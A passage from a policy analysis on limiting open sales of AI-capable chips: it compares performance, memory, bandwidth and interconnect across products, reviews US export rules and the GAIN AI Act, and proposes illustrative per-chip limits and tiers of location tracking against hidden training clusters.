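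The roofline gives only an upper limit on a chip's performance. Tom's Hardware calculates that a group of 128 Jalapeño chips has enough bandwidth to read a trillion-parameter model more than 2,000 times per second, but adds that actual performance is far lower. A rule-maker can use the roofline to see which property limits a chip's performance, but has to test the chip to learn how fast it runs.

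### How much the memory holds

Capacity decides whether a model fits on one chip. Besides the parameters, running a model takes room for a cache, in which the chip keeps what the model has already read. Some open models of about 32 billion parameters need roughly a quarter of a megabyte of cache per token at 16-bit precision. A coding agent that has read 262,000 tokens would then need nearly 70 gigabytes of cache on top of the 16 for the model. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so it could not hold even one such session. (Many newer models compress the cache, and the numbers for those are much lower.)

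PCQuest's *AMD challenges Nvidia with new Instinct MI400 GPUs* reports that AMD's recent MI450X has 288 gigabytes of memory and the MI455X has 432, with the same arithmetic performance, bandwidth and connections. If a model occupies 200 gigabytes, the MI450X has 88 gigabytes left for users' caches and the MI455X has 232. The MI455X could then serve about 2.6 times as many long sessions when memory capacity is the constraint. Limits on TPP and bandwidth would apply equally to both chips.

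A capacity limit should count only memory above some minimum speed, though, because almost anyone can attach a large disk. TechRadar's *Kioxia says enterprise SSDs can serve as a viable alternative to HBM* describes a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that can read directly from 1.1 petabytes of flash storage. The flash holds about 82 times as much as the rack's HBM but delivers only 1/320 of its bandwidth. That is about 25 gigabytes per second per chip, far too slow to read a whole model for every token.

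If each card has little memory, someone evading the sale limits to train a model has to split each copy of it across more cards, so the value of limiting memory capacity depends on how well those cards can communicate.

### Links between chips

Nvidia connects H100s with its own system, NVLink. According to ALLPCB, an electronics site, NVLink on the H100 carries roughly seven times as much data per second as PCI Express, the standard slot in an ordinary computer. The RTX 5090 has only PCI Express, which can move 64 gigabytes per second in each direction. Sending the 20-gigabyte block from the previous section's training example would take an H100 about 0.04 seconds over NVLink and an RTX 5090 about 0.3 seconds over PCI Express. It would take 16 seconds between computers on an ordinary 10-gigabit office network.

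Interconnect therefore limits both training on many chips and running a model too large for one chip. If a rule doesn't cover interconnect, a maker could sell modest chips with excellent links, and a few hundred of them could work almost like one large processor. This would defeat much of the purpose of a single-unit limit, because the fraction *e* in the earlier formula would approach 1.

The links between machines are partly under the buyer's control. Anyone with a spare slot can add a 400-gigabit data-centre network card, which moves 50 gigabytes per second each way. A limit on the chip can't prevent that, and can only ensure that the card exchanges data no faster than its slot allows. An interconnect limit is therefore most useful against hidden training of large models, and does little against the low-communication work described in the previous section.

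### Six products, four rankings

The table compares an H100 with five products people can buy for a home or office. The figures come from the makers' specifications, converted to dense rates where necessary. Apple publishes no comparable arithmetic rate, so the Mac Studio's rate is an estimate based on its graphics processor.

| Product | TPP | Memory (GB) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Links, both directions (GB/s) |
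|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 (data-centre chip) | 15,800 | 80 | 3,350 | 1,028 |
| Nvidia RTX PRO 6000 (workstation card) | about 8,000 | 96 | 1,792 | 128 |
| Nvidia RTX 5090 (gaming card) | 6,700 | 32 | 1,792 | 128 |
| Sony PlayStation 5 Pro (console) | about 2,400 | 16 | 576 | 0.25 |
| Nvidia DGX Spark (desktop for AI work) | about 2,000 | 128 | 273 | 50 |
| Apple Mac Studio with M3 Ultra (unified-memory computer) | about 900 | 512 | 819 | about 120 |

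The table counts both NVLink and the slot as links for the H100, but only the network port for the console. Unified memory is a single pool shared by the main processor and the graphics processor. The 2025 Mac Studio offered up to 512 gigabytes of it at its release.

The Mac Studio ranks last in arithmetic performance and first in memory. A model with 670 billion parameters, rounded to four bits each, takes up 335 gigabytes. It fits in one Mac Studio but would need five H100s or eleven RTX 5090s. But the Mac Studio would be far too slow for training. At half its estimated peak performance, it would take more than 20 years to perform 10²² operations, the level at which MIRI's draft treaty begins to require approval.

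The console has a higher TPP than either the DGX Spark or the Mac Studio because Sony built in fast 8-bit arithmetic for sharpening game images. But its 16 gigabytes of memory and home network port make it the weakest of the six for large AI models. The DGX Spark, which Nvidia sells specifically for AI work, has the lowest memory bandwidth in the table. It can generate at most about 17 tokens per second with the 32-billion-parameter model, compared with 112 for the gaming card. But it has four times the gaming card's memory, so a developer can try out models too large for the card.

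Nvidia's workstation card and gaming card use the same chip design and have the same bandwidth, but the workstation card has three times the memory. The gaming card drops to half speed when it keeps 32-bit totals and the workstation card does not, so the workstation card's peak rate for ordinary training is about 2.4 times that of the gaming card. Its TPP is only about 20 percent higher, so a limit based on TPP would treat the two cards as nearly equal.

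To match the example cluster of 1,000 H100e, an evader would need about 2,400 RTX 5090s by TPP, about 4,700 by peak training rate, or about 1,900 by bandwidth for generating text. The count is therefore uncertain by a factor of 2.5, even before accounting for network losses. The previous section's conversion of three cards to one H100 falls within this range.

### Separate limits or one score

The simplest way to combine the properties is to set a limit for each and control any chip that reaches one of them. The U.S. Senate's *GAIN AI Act of 2025* (2025), a bill to give American customers first refusal on advanced chips before makers export them to countries of concern, takes this approach. It counts a chip as advanced if it meets any of these tests:

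- a TPP of at least 4,800
- a TPP of at least 2,400 with a performance density of at least 1.6
- a TPP of at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes per second, interconnect of at least 1,100, or a sum of the two of at least 1,700

A chip also counts if export law already lists it or if it is substantially similar to a listed chip. Without the limit on the sum of memory and interconnect bandwidth, a maker could offer 1,399 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth and 1,099 of interconnect and stay under both separate limits.

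The bill is not law. BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service, lists the House version's referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee in October 2025 as its last action. But according to the U.S. Congress record, another Senate bill, S. 4456, contains the same bandwidth limits, so legislators evidently wanted to keep them.

Bandwidth affects which chips a rule covers. A Senate amendment printed in the Congressional Record (2025) declared a policy of denying export licences for the most powerful chips, including those with a TPP of 4,800 or more. The H20 falls far below that figure. But Tom's Hardware's *'Doomer science fiction': Nvidia blasts proposed US bill* (2025) and Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* both report that the GAIN AI Act's bandwidth test covers the chip.

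The tests give odd results when applied to the six products. The H100, the workstation card and the gaming card all exceed the limits for TPP and memory bandwidth. The PlayStation's TPP is about 2,400, which gives a density above 3.2 for any chip smaller than 750 square millimetres. A console chip is much smaller than that, so the PlayStation would count as an advanced chip. The DGX Spark probably would too. The Mac Studio can hold the largest model of the six but falls below every limit, because the list has no test for memory capacity.

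The bill then exempts chips not designed or marketed for data centres, such as those in consoles and gaming cards. This is reasonable in a bill about the supply of data-centre chips, but the same exemption in a rule meant to prevent hidden clusters of consumer cards would exclude those cards. It also makes a chip's status depend on how it is marketed. Nvidia sells server and workstation editions of the RTX PRO 6000 with the same chip design and memory capacity, and the bill might cover one and exempt the other.

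The US rule of January 2026 uses fewer limits. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened case-by-case review to some exports to China, but only for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters must also report interconnect, peak power and the capacity of any memory in the chip's own package, but the rule sets no limit on these. Its definition of memory bandwidth covers both HBM and graphics memory, and includes any memory traffic that a maker doesn't count as interconnect. A rule for consumer chips could copy these definitions almost unchanged, though it would need far lower limits.

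When a rule limits each measure separately, makers design chips that fall just under the limits. Nvidia's RTX 5090 D v2, a version of the gaming card for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 4,750 and memory bandwidth of 1,344 gigabytes per second, just under limits of 4,800 and 1,400. Under export law this can look like evasion, but for a single-unit limit it is closer to success, since the aim is to make the chips on open sale weaker. The problem is that a maker that can no longer compete on arithmetic or bandwidth may compete on something the rule doesn't limit, such as memory capacity.

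Legislators can also freeze the list of technical parameters for too long. The GAIN AI Act would let officials add new ones only after 36 months. At the doubling time that Del Sozzo and colleagues found, the 16-bit performance of Nvidia's data-centre chips would more than quadruple over that period.

The alternative is a single score for effective performance, such as the Inference Performance Index that Epoch AI published in November 2026. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) presents the index as a way to compare chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. According to a Russian news report, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), the index estimates how many requests a chip can serve at once when a model is acting as an agent, carrying out a long task in many steps. Each request has 262,000 tokens already in the cache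 and adds about 1,000 new ones. The result depends on arithmetic, memory capacity, bandwidth, links and support for low precision.

By this index, one Nvidia GB300 equals eight H200s, a much larger lead than it has in 8-bit arithmetic. The choice of measure also changes the apparent growth of the world's computing power. Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, applied the index to all the AI chips sold up to the middle of 2026. Inference capacity had grown 4.6 times in a year, while 8-bit arithmetic capacity had grown 2.6 times. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the GB300, supplied about 73 percent of the inference capacity and 50 percent of the 8-bit capacity.

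A score like this is closer to what a rule-maker wants to know. In the earlier formula, *L* was a chip's theoretical performance, so *e* had to account for every kind of loss. If *L* is instead a score that already accounts for each chip's own memory, *e* only has to account for the losses between chips, which are easier to reason about.

However, a chip's score depends on the job being measured. Epoch AI's index assumes a long context and a data centre, and a lone gaming card would probably score very badly because the cache would not fit in its memory. The same card can run a small model that writes short programs all day. The index also doesn't account for how mature a chip's software is. When Epoch AI checked the index with the model Kimi K3, the GB300 achieved only about half the predicted throughput. An error of that size is tolerable in an estimate of world capacity, but it would give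 a maker good grounds to challenge a decision that its card was illegal to sell singly.

The two methods work better together. A regulator can calculate a chip's score for several jobs, such as training a medium-sized model, serving short requests and serving long ones. It should judge the chip by its highest score rather than its average, because an evader will pick the job that suits the hardware. The regulator can then use the result to set separate legal limits on performance, memory, bandwidth and networking, because a shop or customs officer can check a specification more easily than a model of agentic inference. It can also use the scores to tell when the limits need revising. These limits would still catch some harmless products, particularly computers that video editors buy for their large memory, so a memory limit should probably apply only to products that also exceed a minimum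 bandwidth.

### Who should test the chips

The January 2026 rule requires independent laboratories to examine every shipment before it leaves the United States and confirm that TPP, memory bandwidth, interconnect and the capacity of packaged memory are no higher than the exporter declared. A laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, do the testing there and be free of control by companies from China or the other restricted states. It may not have a financial stake in any party to the sale or earn anything from the sale except its fee. The Bureau of Industry and Security can withdraw a laboratory's status at any time and for any reason.

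The laboratory may test a representative sample that it chooses itself. This works well if the maker has altered a noticeable share of the chips. If 5 percent of a shipment exceeds the declared specification, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 percent chance of including at least one such chip. If only one chip in a thousand does, a sample of that size will miss them all about 94 percent of the time. That hardly matters for a single-unit limit, because an evader needs thousands of strong cards to build a cluster, and rare exceptions won't supply enough.

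For consumer chips, it would be enough to test each model before it goes on sale and then test cards bought at random from shops. Examining every shipment would be excessive because the same few models ship by the million. The cards should come from shops because a maker that chose the samples could send the laboratory a specially weakened batch.

A regulator can start with public benchmarks. MLCommons (2026), an industry consortium, runs MLPerf Inference, a set of reproducible tests designed to work across different types of chip. It updated five of the eleven data-centre tests in April 2026. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, warns in *About InferenceX* that participants in static benchmarks often submit software built for the test, and it runs its own measurements instead. Public benchmarks cover consumer products less thoroughly than data-centre chips. Artificial Analysis' *Testing inference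 at all system scales* lists workstation tests as coming in late 2026.

Under a sale limit, a maker would want a low score if a high one would keep its product out of the shops. It could release a card with poor software, pass the test and improve the software after millions of people had bought it. In public benchmarks, makers want the highest possible score, so the danger is exaggeration. AMD claimed that its MI455X was up to 30 percent faster than Nvidia's latest system, but PCQuest notes that AMD compared its own laboratory measurement with a result Nvidia had published earlier.

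A laboratory therefore has to measure the hardware's best performance, using software optimized for speed. It also has to establish whether a restriction is in the silicon or only in the software. In 2021 Nvidia sold a gaming card, the RTX 3060, with a restriction meant to make it unattractive for mining cryptocurrency, then released a driver that accidentally removed the restriction. If software can restore a card's full speed, the regulator should measure it at full speed.

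The American rule's ownership conditions would not suit an international agreement. China would have no reason to trust laboratories that must be headquartered in the United States and that the US government can disqualify at its discretion, and the United States would object to equivalent Chinese conditions. Each side could instead test the same card models in its own laboratories, using cards bought in both countries, and compare results with the other. Performance tests suit this arrangement because either side can repeat them on a card bought from any shop, without learning the maker's design secrets.

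## Setting the limit for chips sold singly

A regulator that can measure a chip still has to set the limits for open sale. Neither the Plan A announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues nor Astral Codex Ten's account of the plan's chip rules gives a maximum performance, memory, bandwidth or networking speed for a chip sold singly. The closest thing to a limit in the Astral Codex Ten account is a price. Its author reasons that because an H100 costs about $40,000, a cheaper device almost certainly doesn't contain a chip of that type. This should reassure laptop owners, but price would make a poor legal limit because Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000 workstation card came out at under $10,000 and has about half the H100's TPP.

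Plan A has some caps counted in H100e, but they are not for chips sold singly. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay on the plan, lists a worldwide cap of 100,000 H100e for answering consumers' requests without keeping any record of them, 100 million with a weaker, probabilistic promise of privacy, and 100 billion with no promise of privacy. Each cap applies to a pool of computing power in monitored data centres, so a shop could not apply it to a graphics card.

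The planners may not need a strict sale limit, because they accept some risk from hidden projects. In the discussion under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, one of them estimated that a covert project would have about a thirtieth of the computing power that the leading laboratories had before the deal. He gave it around a 10 percent chance of secretly reaching AI better than top human experts before 2040, and gave the deal around a 50 percent chance of collapsing or badly degrading by then. A government that shares those estimates has more reason to worry about keeping the deal in place than about sales of graphics cards.

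### Three trial limits

The three limits tested here are illustrations, and nobody has proposed them. They allow 0.3, 1 and 3 H100e per chip. Each also caps memory, counting only memory faster than 500 gigabytes per second, and caps links at 150 gigabytes per second. A chip that exceeds the cap on computing power, memory or links needs registration or a licence.

The link cap allows the standard slot in a desktop computer, which carries 128 gigabytes per second counting both directions. A legal text would have to state that the cap counts both directions, because published figures differ on this. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100's NVLink at 450 gigabytes per second, which is the figure for each direction, while NVIDIA lists it at 900, which is the sum.

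| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Performance limit | 0.3 H100e (TPP about 4,750) | 1 H100e (TPP about 15,800) | 3 H100e (TPP about 47,500) |
| Cap on fast memory | 32 GB | 96 GB | 192 GB |
| Cap on links, both directions | 150 GB/s | 150 GB/s | 150 GB/s |
| Still on open sale | PlayStation 5 Pro, DGX Spark | PlayStation 5 Pro, DGX Spark, RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000 | the same four |
| Off open sale | H100, RTX PRO 6000, RTX 5090, Mac Studio (512 GB) | H100, Mac Studio (512 GB) | the same two |
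| Units for 1,000 H100e, using the strongest of the six still on sale | 6,600 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Units for 1,000 H100e, using a chip built exactly to the limit | 3,300 | 1,000 | 330 |

The counts assume that the chips lose nothing by working together. If half the performance goes to waste, they double.

The middle and high limits have the same effect on the products in the table today, but they differ in what they would let makers build next. Under the high limit, a maker could openly sell a card with three times the arithmetic performance of an H100, and about forty ordinary eight-card servers would make up the example cluster. A regulator that tests a limit only against current products would miss this difference, so the last row of the table matters more than the one above it.

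The low limit is weaker than it looks, because the 6,600 units are PlayStations, which have little memory, a home network port and an operating system that restricts what owners can run. An evader would more likely buy Nvidia's next gaming card down, the RTX 5080. Each has about 0.23 H100e, so about 4,400 would be enough. That number would fall once makers designed cards to fit the limit. The RTX 5090 D v2 already has almost exactly 0.3 H100e, and about 3,300 of those would be enough.

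Moving from the middle limit to the low one raises the count from about 2,000 cards to between 3,300 and 4,400, but it also requires everyone who wants a top gaming card or a workstation card to register. That seems a heavy burden for roughly a doubling, unless the authority would be likely to notice 4,000 purchases but not 2,000.

Memory caps, unlike performance limits, can force an owner to split a training copy of a model across several closely linked cards. A 160-gigabyte training copy of the earlier 10-billion-parameter model needs five such cards at the low cap and two at the middle one, but it fits on a single card at the high cap. An owner could then keep each card in a separate house and combine them through low-communication training, and the cap on links would achieve very little.

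The Mac Studio is a hard case because it has only about 0.06 H100e, too little for anyone to build a training cluster from it, but its 512 gigabytes of fast memory exceed all three caps. Apple also sold a 96-gigabyte version, which would pass the middle and high caps. A government can exempt the Mac Studio if the rule is meant to prevent secret training. If the worry is thousands of hidden copies of a large model, the government has good reason to care about the Mac Studio, since each one can hold a copy.

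The right limit then depends on how many purchases the authority can reliably notice. If half the performance is wasted, the low limit works when the authority can notice an accumulation of 6,700 cards, the middle limit when it can notice 2,000, and the high limit when it can notice about 670. None of the trial limits helps much against a cluster at the 16-H100 line in MIRI's draft treaty. Without any waste, 54 cards at the low limit would reach that line, as would 16 at the middle limit or 6 at the high limit.

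### How Nvidia designed around export limits

The United States has already tried a limit that covered a gaming card. Its first broad controls on AI chips, in October 2022, covered a chip only if it reached both 4,800 on the measure that became TPP and 600 gigabytes per second on its links to other chips. Nvidia got under the link threshold. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Gimps H100 Hopper GPU to Sell as H800 to China*, the company cut the A100's link speed from 600 gigabytes per second to 400 and sold the result in China as the A800, then roughly halved the H100's link speed to make the H800. Slower links make training take longer, but the chips kept their full arithmetic speed for AI.

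Nvidia's top gaming card, the RTX 4090, went on sale the same month. Its TPP was about 5,300, above the threshold. But it had no NVLink and connected only through an ordinary computer's expansion slot, so the rule did not apply to it.

BIS closed the gap in October 2023 by dropping the test for links, so that any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence for China, however slow its links were. Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres stayed exempt below 4,800, because the new performance-density test did not apply to them. BIS had meant to restrict the A800 and H800, but the change also covered the RTX 4090, a games card about 10 percent over the limit. A licence exception let exporters ship such cards if they notified BIS and it did not object.

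Nvidia instead built the RTX 4090 D, which it announced in December 2023 for the Chinese market. The card had about 11 percent fewer cores than the RTX 4090 and a TPP of about 4,700, but kept the same 24 gigabytes of memory and the same bandwidth. Nvidia said it was about 5 percent slower in games.

The change made little difference to a rule against hidden clusters. The example cluster would take about 3,400 of the new cards, compared with about 3,000 of the originals. The new card also generates text almost as fast as the original, because bandwidth sets the speed of that task. A limit 10 percent below the best product weakens that product by about 10 percent. To make an evader need several times as many cards, a regulator has to set the limit several times lower, and buyers will notice the weaker performance.

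The larger danger is that chipmakers will improve whatever the rule doesn't limit. The 2023 export thresholds did not limit memory bandwidth, which is the main strength of Nvidia's H20. *The H20 Problem*, a paper from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the H20 20 percent ahead of the H100 at running models, although export law allowed the H20 and banned the H100.

The trial limits avoid the weakness of the 2022 rule, because a chip has to pass every test to stay on open sale. But Nvidia could still get a chip under the middle limit by slowing its links, as it did with the H800. An H100 has exactly 1 H100e and less than 96 gigabytes of memory, so only the cap on links bars it from open sale. With links slowed to 150 gigabytes per second, it would become a legal consumer product, and a thousand of them would make the example cluster. A lower memory cap, such as 64 gigabytes,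 would prevent this, but it would also take the workstation card off open sale.

### Gaming cards as substitutes

*Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, from IAPS, is the closest study of what someone could achieve with gaming cards. It estimates how many high-end cards Chinese buyers could stockpile by 2035 in three simulated cases: legal imports modest enough not to provoke Washington, massive legal imports, and imports under better enforcement, which pushes some of the buying into smuggling. The study appears to date from about 2024, since it cites the budget request for fiscal year 2025, so its estimates predate the RTX 5090 and most of the restrictions that followed.

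IAPS finds that a well-funded effort could stockpile hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. Better policy and enforcement would cut that number to about a third. The stockpile could reproduce GPT-4 and, within five years, train a model with the computing power that IAPS expected for GPT-5. But it would supply at most a fifth as much computing power as China's own AI chips, and would not keep up with the frontier.

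This study looks at a country buying openly, so it doesn't show that anyone could hide a stockpile of 300,000 cards. The example cluster, with about 3,000 cards, would be only 1 percent of that stockpile. Price won't stop buyers either. High-end gaming cards cost less than a tenth as much as data-centre chips, and IAPS calculates that they give three to six times as much theoretical performance per dollar.

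IAPS also cites news reports that Chinese workshops rebuild gaming cards for AI work, replacing their memory chips with larger ones or changing their shape to fit servers. If a workshop can turn a 24-gigabyte card into a 48-gigabyte one, it can get around a cap on the memory a card is sold with. The regulator should therefore apply the cap to the most memory the processor can address, or require makers to lock the processor to the amount it was sold with.

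IAPS was sceptical of limits of any kind. It recommended that BIS keep, for the time being, its distinction between chips "designed or marketed" for data centres and all others, because nobody had proposed a technical definition that chip designers could not game. It wanted BIS to replace the distinction eventually, and meanwhile to refuse exceptions for any future gaming card well suited to large AI jobs. The advice makes sense for exports, where an official can look at each new card and refuse it. A shop can't do that, so a single-unit limit needs a technical definition, even an imperfect one. The A800, the H20 and the RTX 4090 D suggest that makers will game such a definition, and that the regulator should judge a limit by the strongest chip that fits under it.

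### A thousand chips below the threshold

Even a well-chosen limit on individual chips does not address the danger posed by many chips together. In August 2025 John Moolenaar, chairman of the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), wrote to the US commerce secretary about the same problem in export law. He warned of "death by a thousand sub‑threshold chips" and argued that the previous administration had focused too much on particular kinds of chip and too little on China's total computing power.

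Moolenaar proposed using two rules together. One would limit each chip based on its total processing performance, performance density, interconnect speed and memory bandwidth. The other would limit China's total computing power, from both domestic and imported chips, to 10 percent of America's. BIS would then judge an application by how much the chips would add to China's total as well as by their specifications, so it could refuse chips that met the per-chip limit if China's total was already too high.

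Evidence from data-centre chips supports his worry. IFP observes that the performance of a single chip matters little strategically when buyers can network different chips in similar ways, because they can add chips until the cluster is powerful enough. The B30A, a cut-down chip that Nvidia hoped to sell in China, has about half the performance of its flagship B300. Yet IFP estimates that a cluster of B30As would cost only about 20 percent more than an equally powerful cluster of B300s.

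Gaming cards are less interchangeable because they have slow links and little memory. This is the best argument for capping link speed and memory in the trial limits, since a performance limit alone would let makers sell small chips that combine as easily as B30As.

Limits on the total also allow a large number of chips. If the United States had 10 million H100e, 10 percent of that would be a million, enough for a thousand clusters the size of the example. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, calculates that China could acquire almost 900,000 H200-equivalents even under the 50 percent cap in the January 2026 export rule (CNAS 2026). Caps this large can preserve one country's lead over another, but nobody can use them to tell whether someone has put one-thousandth of the total in a warehouse.

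A cap on each project's purchases addresses the problem more directly. An analysis published by Fudan University in Shanghai describes US controls, much like the Commerce Department's withdrawn draft, that ease small purchases but require prior approval once a project's purchases pass 1,000 chips. The analysis argues that the easier treatment of small buyers actually draws scattered, low-end demand into an American regulatory network. A per-project cap is weak against covert clusters because an evader with eleven front companies can present one cluster as eleven projects, which the authority then has to discover are the same one.

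### A fixed limit or a moving one

Moolenaar's limit for single chips, which he called a rolling technical threshold, would also move. American firms could sell China chips no more than marginally better than the best that Chinese companies make at commercial scale, and BIS would learn that level from an annual intelligence assessment. He objected to limits tied to American progress, such as permission to sell Nvidia's fourth-best chip, because these rise whenever Nvidia's chips improve, even if China's don't.

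Part of this reasoning applies here, because requiring registration for a chip achieves little if an evader can buy a stronger one elsewhere without registering. But if an agreement also covers Huawei's chips, there may be no such outside supplier, and improvements in Chinese chips would then not be a reason to raise the limit.

A fixed limit is easier for makers and officials at first. Makers know years ahead what they can sell, which matters because a new chip takes years to design, and officials don't have to negotiate every change with the industry. The limit becomes stricter as products improve, but fairly slowly. The TPP of Nvidia's top gaming card rose from about 5,300 in 2022 to about 6,700 in 2025. At that pace, Nvidia's top card would reach the middle limit in about 2033 and the high one in the early 2040s. The fixed cap on links might become a problem sooner, because the next version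 of the standard slot doubles its speed to 256 gigabytes per second, which would put every card that uses it over the cap.

The regulator could instead raise the limit as gaming cards improve, so that it never affects shops. An evader would then need fewer cards after each increase, even if the size of cluster that matters stays the same. The example cluster would take about 3,000 of the 2022 cards or 2,400 of the 2025 cards.

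To hold the danger constant, the regulator would have to lower the limit over time. Suppose better algorithms cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by a factor of three each year, as assumed earlier. For an evader to still need 3,300 cards, a limit of 0.3 H100e would have to fall to 0.1 after one year, below the PlayStation 5 Pro and the DGX Spark. It would have to fall to 0.033 after two years, below the Mac Studio, and to about 0.01 after three. People would then need a licence for recent high-end phones, whose AI units perform about 35 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or nearly 0.02 H100e.

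No government could keep lowering the limit for long as algorithms improve. Astral Codex Ten reaches much the same conclusion about Plan A as a whole. It argues that once academic-grade hardware can train a dangerous AI, anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers, and a deal between sides that don't trust each other becomes impossible. This is one reason the planners want to get what they need from the deal within a couple of decades. A sale limit can delay the problem for some time, but only while the smallest dangerous cluster is still much bigger than anything ordinary people own.

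A compromise would be to fix the limit for a few years and announce any change well before it takes effect. At each review, the authority should consider lowering the limit if training has become cheaper, and raising it only if the authority has become better at noticing when someone accumulates chips. It should also check whether the limit still measures the right things. *The Case for More Fine-Grained Tracking of Compute for AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that some new designs keep a model's data in SRAM, very fast memory on the processor itself, so the amount of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) reveals almost nothing about their performance. A cap on HBM and graphics memory would miss these chips, even if the authority adjusted the number often.

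Hobbyists can reasonably object to a limit that never rises. Many of them build home computers from retired server parts, and the chips restricted today will be cheap in ten years. If the limit stays at 1 H100e, a used H100 will still need a licence when it costs no more than a television. Whether the limit should rise depends on whether the chip has become less dangerous as well as cheaper, and it will have become more dangerous if algorithms keep improving.

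### If consumer production doubles

If consumer production heads for about twice its present level, Plan A has a fallback that applies to the total supply, not to single chips. The planners could choose tradable permits, chips redesigned so that they can't train AI, or both. If they chose both, according to Astral Codex Ten, the redesigned chips would have no limit. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but makers would have to pay for the right to produce it and would presumably pass on the cost.

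The figure of two comes from the estimate that one frontier training run would take 5 to 10 percent of the world's phones and computers. If the number of equally powerful devices doubled, the same run would take only 2.5 to 5 percent, and it would be harder to be confident that no government could secretly enlist that many. People keep their devices for years, so the number in use lags behind production, and a trigger based on production therefore gives some warning.

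But a trigger based on all consumer hardware could miss a boom in gaming cards, the parts that best suit a hidden cluster. If these cards supplied a tenth of consumer computing power, doubling their supply would raise the total by only 10 percent. A rule-maker who adopts the fallback should therefore count strong graphics cards separately from phones.

If the government issues tradable permits and requires one for every chip, a maker gets the most from each permit by building the most powerful chip it can, which works against a single-unit limit. If permits are counted in H100e instead, an RTX 5090 uses 0.42 of a permit and a weak laptop chip uses hardly any, so makers have a reason to keep their chips' performance modest. Both kinds of permit control how much computing power is added worldwide each year, but neither prevents one buyer from collecting it.

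The mining restriction on Nvidia's RTX 3060 is a discouraging precedent for the redesign option. The card launched in February 2021 with a limiter that detected the mining of Ethereum, then the most profitable coin to mine on graphics cards, and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another so that nobody could remove the restriction. A month later, the company accidentally released a driver without it. Nvidia then strengthened the limiter and extended it to other cards, but by late summer miners had software that restored about 70 percent of full speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash released a version that restored all of it. The limiter had lasted about 15 months, while a deal like Plan A would need one that could hold out against governments for years.

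Training would also be harder to recognise than mining. An Ethereum miner repeats one publicly known calculation with a distinctive pattern of memory use. Training consists mostly of multiplying tables of numbers, and games now do a lot of this too when they sharpen images. A limiter strict enough to catch training disguised as a game would probably slow real games as well.

Removing capability from a chip works better than trying to detect misuse. IAPS notes that Nvidia has artificially limited the AI performance of some consumer cards, which gives businesses a reason to buy its more expensive products. One such restriction, the half-speed arithmetic with 32-bit totals described in the previous section, has survived several generations of gaming cards. Makers could go further, with less memory, slower links and arithmetic too imprecise for training. But each of these restrictions slows training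 without preventing it. Halving a card's speed only doubles the number of cards an evader needs, as does halving the single-unit limit.

Coarse arithmetic is also good enough to run a finished model, so a few thousand cards that are very bad at training models could still run a great many copies of a stolen model. If the planners chose both options, makers could produce such cards without limit, because redesigned chips would need no permits. Makers would also have a strong motive to redesign chips as little as the regulator would accept. An exemption from permits would therefore need its own test, covering both how well the chip runs models and how badly it trains them.

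## Assigning location-tracking duties by tier

The regulator has to decide how closely to track chips that are too strong for open sale. Tracking them all equally closely would waste money, because the cost depends mostly on the number of chips, while the danger depends on their combined performance. Suppose, for illustration, that it costs $20 a year to register one chip and check its location. Tracking 1,000 H100e then costs $20,000 a year if they are H100s, $48,000 if they are RTX 5090s, and about $1 million if they are recent high-end phones, each worth nearly 0.02 H100e. Losing track of one H100 matters about as much as losing track of 50 phones.

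### From two classes to four

Astral Codex Ten describes only two classes of hardware under Plan A: AI chips, and phones and laptops. Makers and buyers of AI chips, and the data centres that house the chips, must register with the government and submit to inspections. Buyers need permission to resell. Data centres must also be very secure against cyberattack, and their chips would eventually carry software that lets either the United States or China halt their work. None of these rules apply to phones or laptops.

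Astral Codex Ten compares these rules with American controls on addictive medicines. Factories and pharmacies register, and the pharmacy enters each sale in a database that every doctor in the state can check. The author, a doctor, finds the paperwork extremely aggravating, but a month's supply of Xanax still costs only $14. American law also sorts these drugs into tiers, with Xanax in Schedule IV and stimulants such as Adderall in the stricter Schedule II.

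Chips could also be graded by tier. The four tiers below are illustrative, and no one has proposed them. Their boundaries are the three trial limits from the previous section. Each chip's TPP is the highest it reaches at any precision, as in export law.

| | Tier 1: no duty | Tier 2: sale record | Tier 3: location checks | Tier 4: registered sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance | up to 0.3 H100e | above 0.3, up to 1 | above 1, up to 3 | above 3 |
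| Examples | PlayStation 5 Pro, DGX Spark | RTX 5090, RTX PRO 6000, Mac Studio (512 GB) | H100, TPUv7 | GB300, Jalapeño |
| Who reports | nobody | the seller | the owner | the site's operator |
| What they report | nothing | buyer, model, serial number | chip's identity and address | full inventory, including arrivals, departures and repairs |
| How often | never | once, at the sale | weekly | daily, with surprise inspections |
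| How precisely | not at all | delivery address | declared address, with the region confirmed remotely | building |
| If a chip falls silent | nothing | nothing, since it never reports | three days to explain, then an inspection | an inspection within a day |

Two further rules cover chips whose arithmetic rate understates their usefulness. Any chip with more than 96 gigabytes of fast memory goes into at least Tier 2, which is why the Mac Studio is in that tier. Any chip with links faster than 150 gigabytes per second goes into at least Tier 3. Without this second rule, the H100 would need only a sale record, and the H20 would need nothing.

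A Tier 3 owner declares an address, but a remote check may confirm only that the chip is in the right region. Such a check can detect a chip that has gone abroad, but not that forty owners in one city have moved their chips into the same warehouse. Inspectors would therefore also have to visit some of the declared addresses without warning.

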